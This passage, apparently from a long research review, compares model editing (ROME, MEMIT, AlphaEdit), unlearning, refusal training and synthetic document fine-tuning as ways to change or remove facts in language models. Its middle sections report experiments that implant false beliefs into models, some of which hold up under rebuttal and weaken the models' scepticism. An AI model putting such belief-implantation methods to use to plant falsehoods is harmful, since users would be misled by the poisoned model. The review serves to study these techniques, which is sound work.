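| ROME | 64.4 | 61.4 | 49.4 |
| MEMIT | 65.7 | 64.7 | 51.6 |
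| AlphaEdit | 98.9 | 94.2 | 67.9 |

AlphaEdit did best in every column, but the model still lost more than 20 points on similar subjects, so the mathematical guarantee is narrower than it seems. It covers only the sampled keys, and in practice it is approximate, because real keys vary at least slightly in every direction and the method has to ignore the directions with the least variation. AlphaEdit's advantage over MEMIT also depends on the model. On GPT-J, an older model, MEMIT reached 98.6% in the first column.

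Researchers had known for some time that repeated edits damage a model. *Model Editing at Scale leads to Gradual and Catastrophic Forgetting* (2024) found that both ROME and MEMIT affected more and more unrelated facts in GPT-J as edits accumulated. The model also forgot earlier edits, almost three times as many with ROME as with MEMIT.

### Why an editor cannot write "not Seattle"

ROME's second step needs a target answer, such as "Paris", because it searches for the v* that maximises that answer's probability. MEMIT and AlphaEdit also need a value to store for each new fact. "The Space Needle is not in Seattle" provides no target, because it would be true if the tower were in Paris, in Lima or nowhere.

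One way to edit in a bare denial would be to search for a value vector that makes "Seattle" unlikely. This is gradient ascent on a vector instead of on the weights, and it could likewise favour a paraphrase such as "the largest city in Washington State".

Another workaround is to use "the statement that the Space Needle is in Seattle" as the subject and "false" as the new object. ROME takes its key from the last token of the subject, which here is "Seattle". The edit would write "false" under the key for the whole phrase, and the key for the Space Needle could keep its old value. The edited model might then call the statement false but still give directions to Seattle when asked how to reach the Space Needle. Nobody seems to have run this experiment, but an edit that targets the statement instead of the Space Needle could reproduce the problem with denial training.

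What remains is to name a new answer, which makes the edit a replacement, or to use a refusal as the answer.

### A refusal as the new object

In *Editing as Unlearning*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2026) used editing methods to make models answer questions with refusals such as "I don't know", and compared the results with standard unlearning. One of their comparison methods, direct preference optimisation (DPO), fine-tunes a model to prefer an "I don't know" reply, so it closely resembles denial training. The experiment therefore compares editing and fine-tuning with much the same target.

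The table gives results for Llama 2 7B on 40 facts from its pretraining. The scores measure how many of the true answer's words appear in the model's reply. Before any treatment the score was 0.82.

| Method | Facts to forget | The same facts, rephrased | Facts to keep |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient ascent | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| Gradient difference | 0.30 | 0.42 | 0.62 |
| DPO towards "I don't know" | 0.36 | 0.52 | 0.45 |
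| ROME | 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.04 |
| WISE | 0.28 | 0.46 | 0.76 |
| AlphaEdit | 0.08 | 0.14 | 0.69 |

Gradient ascent and ROME ruined the model. AlphaEdit suppressed the facts more thoroughly than DPO, held up better when the questions changed, and did less harm to other facts. On contracts that Li and colleagues had first taught the model by fine-tuning, AlphaEdit still suppressed the chosen answers more than DPO (0.05 against 0.18), but its score on facts to keep fell from 1.0 to 0.25, while DPO scored 0.86. Li and colleagues suggest that pretraining and fine-tuning store knowledge differently and that editing works better on knowledge from pretraining. Whatever the cause, editing could look worse in an experiment on implanted facts than it would on errors from pretraining.

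ROME failed because 40 separate edits were too many for it. The same refusal can answer any question, so Li and colleagues joined several questions into one and made a single edit for each group, with a refusal as the answer. With 80 facts in groups of five, ROME and MEMIT did almost as well as AlphaEdit on a score that combined forgetting and retention.

The replies were sometimes odd. The model edited with AlphaEdit, for example, replied "204 years ago" when asked who wrote *Pride and Prejudice*. When the model first wrote a tailored refusal for each question and the editor used that refusal as the target, the replies became more sensible and leaked less on rephrased questions.

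None of this shows whether the fact was removed or only suppressed, because a model that declines every question about Jane Austen gets a nearly perfect score either way. WISE, for example, stores its edits in a separate side memory and consults that memory for the edited questions, so the original weights can keep everything they held. Li and colleagues measured replies to questions, and the obvious next step would be the retraining test.

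### Tests of knock-on effects

Two benchmarks from 2023 tested whether an edited model's other answers change to match the new fact. For example, if the edit moves the Space Needle to Paris, the model should also place it in France and answer that a visitor from London doesn't need to cross an ocean to reach it.

*MQuAKE* (2023) tests edited models with questions that chain an edited fact to others. When the edits reflected real changes, such as a new head of state, most editing methods performed almost perfectly on the edited fact itself, but GPT-J's accuracy on the chained questions fell far below its level before the edits. Accuracy fell further as more facts were edited at once. Telling the model to write out its reasoning helped substantially, which suggests that the edit worked best when the model first stated the new fact and then continued from what it had written.

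*Evaluating the Ripple Effects of Knowledge Editing in Language Models* (2023) used its RippleEdits benchmark to test several kinds of implied change, and likewise found that the leading methods often left related facts inconsistent. Some of this inconsistency follows from how the editors work. An edit to the key "Space Needle" has no direct effect on the key "Paris", so the model may answer a question about famous towers in Paris as it did before. *Mass-Editing Memory in a Transformer* gives the example that "Tim Cook is CEO of Apple" and "The CEO of Apple is Tim Cook" need separate edits.

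These results and the model are both old. Editors that train on chained examples, such as CaKE, have since done far better. They improved because they train on uses of the fact, which makes them more like fine-tuning than like ROME.

### The same 24 falsehoods by three methods

Slocum and colleagues made the most thorough comparison of editing with fine-tuning. They used three methods to implant 24 false facts in Llama 3.3 70B, one at a time. The facts covered their four classes of plausibility, from egregious falsehoods to events after the end of the training data.

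For prompting, Claude wrote 20 system prompts to make the falsehood as convincing as possible, and the researchers kept the one that worked best. For editing, they used AlphaEdit. They broke each story, which ran to several paragraphs, into single-sentence claims and turned each claim into an edit with a subject, an old object and a new object, such as "The optimal temperature for cake baking is", 350F and 450F. The third method was synthetic document fine-tuning.

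AlphaEdit did poorly throughout. The edited models often learned one aspect or consequence of the story but did not use it consistently in coding tasks, questions about its implications or rough numerical estimates. What they had learned also did not hold up when challenged. Writing many more versions of each edit did not reliably help.

Prompted models, which had the invented story in their prompt, used the falsehoods in all three kinds of indirect task. But their belief dropped sharply when the researchers told them to answer from first principles, and they often abandoned the claim when a second model argued against it. The models trained on documents mostly kept the claim under both kinds of pressure. Some tried to persuade the opposing model by citing details from the story. Making a reasoning model think for longer, up to about 1,200 tokens, did not weaken the implanted beliefs either.

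Document training worked least well on the egregious falsehoods. Models trained on them used the claims less in practical tasks and often recognised them as false when asked to criticise a text. In a smaller Llama model with 20 false and 20 true implanted facts, the stricter probes likewise detected most of the less plausible falsehoods, but missed all of those about events after the training data ended and three of the five about events shortly before.

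#### Is the comparison fair to editing?

AlphaEdit was built to edit single associations, but these edits were stories. Slocum and colleagues explain that AlphaEdit takes its representation of the subject from the subject's last token, and that this representation also contains everything earlier in the sentence. If an edit begins "The 2022 Kansas abortion amendment passed by a surprisingly narrow margin", the extra words make the representation less specific to the subject. If it is shortened to "The amendment passed by 52%–48%", the model can't connect it to the rest of the story.

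The methods also used very different amounts of material. Document training took about 20 million tokens of synthetic text per claim, costing around $80, and two of the researchers had helped develop it. The researchers did try to improve all three methods before comparing them. The result is good evidence that current editors can't implant a detailed claim, but weaker evidence about a claim that is a single association, like a capital or a birthplace. Fang and colleagues' 94% on rephrased prompts suggests that editors do much better on such claims, though a rephrased prompt is still a direct question.

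### Making a prompted fact stick

Training a model on documents instills a false fact more deeply than prompting does, but it needs a new training run for every claim. Sutradhar and Roger (2026), in *Can You Make Models Believe False Facts in the Prompt?*, tried to combine the advantages of both methods by training one model to believe any fact placed between special tags in its prompt. They wrote documents about thousands of false facts, put each fact in the tags before its documents, and computed the loss on the documents only. They then tested the model on facts it had not seen in training.

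A response counted as belief only if the model acted on the fact without mentioning that it came from the prompt. On simple questions, the original Qwen3-8B did this 9% of the time. The rate was 65% after training on 100 facts and 86% after training on 10,000.

To test how firmly the model held a claim, the researchers asked it whether the claim was accurate, replied that reliable sources contradicted it, and then told the model to correct itself because authoritative references stated the opposite. They ran this exchange four times for each of 80 facts.

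| Model | Still asserts the false fact after two rebuttals |
|---|---|
| Original Qwen3-8B with the fact in its prompt | 0.6% |
| Trained on documents with tagged facts | 47% |
| The same, then rewarded for not citing the prompt | 55% |

Models trained on documents about a single fact resisted this pressure better than either of the trained models in the table. The last row calls for some caution because, as Sutradhar and Roger acknowledge, the reward may have taught the model to stop mentioning the tags without changing how strongly it believed the fact.

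They therefore also examined activations, using a tool that translates them into the words they make more likely, and counted words such as "false" and "mistaken". When the original model had just read a tagged falsehood, about 0.53 of the top ten words were of this kind on average. In the trained model the figure was 0.01, the same as for true facts. Part of that drop reflects a general loss of scepticism, since the trained models also showed weaker signs of falsity when the system prompt contained an untagged false statement.

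The result did not carry over well to a larger model, Qwen3.6-27B. It went along with about 90% of the facts, but it did so without citing the prompt at most 20% of the time.

In one control experiment, they trained the model on the tagged documents alone, and it gave the false version at least 56% of the time even with no tags in the prompt. They had to add ordinary conversations, without tags or with irrelevant facts in them, to confine the effect to prompts with tags. This is the toy model's division between shared and context-dependent weights, in a real network. The tags stated the false fact without calling it false, so the experiment doesn't test denial, but it does show that reliably starting false text with the same opening isn't enough to keep its content out of the model's ordinary answers.

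### What else changes

An implanted fact should change related beliefs and leave unrelated ones alone. A smaller, informal study posted online tested this with three egregious falsehoods in two Llama 3 models, one with 3 billion parameters and one with 8 billion. It used a linear probe to estimate the probability each model assigned to the target claim and to 20 statements that would be more likely if the claim were true.

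| Implanted falsehood | 3B: the claim | 3B: its consequences | 8B: the claim | 8B: its consequences |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A wrong way to bake cakes | 0.27 → 0.80 | 0.48 → 0.75 | 0.09 → 0.47 | 0.47 → 0.45 |
| A dwarf planet discovered in 2024 | 0.94 → 0.99 | 0.82 → 0.87 | 0.85 → 0.94 | 0.68 → 0.62 |
| Arithmetic that varies with location | 0.68 → 0.89 | 0.64 → 0.74 | 0.40 → 0.94 | 0.44 → 0.60 |

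The claim always became more probable, but in the larger model the change carried over to the claim's consequences in only one of three cases. It carried over more reliably in the smaller model, but unrelated beliefs also shifted. The probe is imprecise, though, since it gave the invented planet a probability of 0.94 before any training.

The gap between the probe's readings for plainly true and plainly false statements also narrowed, from 0.88 to between 0.67 and 0.78 in the larger model. The author attributes this to training on falsehoods, but fine-tuning on mathematics narrowed the gap to 0.75, so a change of subject matter could explain much of the narrowing.

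Sutradhar and Roger found clearer side effects. They asked models whether various things were real or fictional, including some they had invented, such as the Ondari River. The original model gave the invented things an average probability of 0.8% of being real. In models trained on documents about one false fact, the average was 34%. These models still classified real things correctly, and mostly did the same for famous fictional ones such as Hogwarts. Training on confident descriptions of something false seems to have made the models more likely to treat unfamiliar names as real. If synthetic documents that correct errors have a similar effect, a developer could fix one error and make the model more likely to accept other falsehoods. True documents may do less harm, but that needs its own test.

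### Implanting a falsehood and removing a fact

Most of the evidence on editing and document training concerns inserting a falsehood into a model. There are several reasons not to infer from it how correcting a falsehood would work.

Implanting a new claim only requires the model to favor it over the old one, while removing a fact requires the old answer to be gone altogether. AlphaEdit's 98.9% came from a test that measures only whether the model finds the new answer more probable than the old one, so a model could pass with the old answer a close second. Document training went further, since it made ordinary probes classify the original fact as false, but a model can still retrieve a fact it represents as false.

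The truth may also seem implausible to a model that learned an error in pretraining. Results with egregious falsehoods suggest that document training produces the most fragile beliefs for implausible claims, so the model might state the correction but abandon it when a user objects.

The table below compares the methods for a fact or claim that the model already holds. The rows come from different models, claims and tests, so the numbers can't be used to rank the methods. The experiments in the last three rows mostly replaced or withheld true facts rather than correcting false ones.

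| Method | What the training or edit targets | Direct answer | Downstream use | Recovery |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Denial | "No", "false" or a refusal | Changes easily | No controlled test; one model used a fact it declined to state, but its makers trained it to do both | Censored models gave many withheld facts again without being taught them; how they were trained is unknown |
| Unlearning | Low probability for the fact's wording, or scrambled activations | Accuracy falls, sometimes with general damage | Often persists; with NPO, forgetting was 72% on direct questions and 27% on backward ones | Most pretrained facts return after retraining; random birthdays mostly did not |
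| Replacement | The true fact | Prefers the true capital in 96–100% of comparisons | 11% correct in the capital game after one kind of false training, 83% after another | No retraining test; a prompt revived the false capital more often in models that had once learned it |
| Explanation | A new fact with a reason and supporting detail | New answer, taken back in about 6% of cases | 67% and 75% of combined questions correct, against 15% and 62% without the article | No evidence |
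| Editing to a new object | A new value for the subject's key | New answer preferred in 99% of cases with AlphaEdit | Weak with ROME and MEMIT on chained questions, and with AlphaEdit on detailed stories | No evidence |
| Editing to a refusal | A refusal as the new answer | Overlap with the true answer falls from 0.82 to 0.08 with AlphaEdit | No evidence | No evidence |
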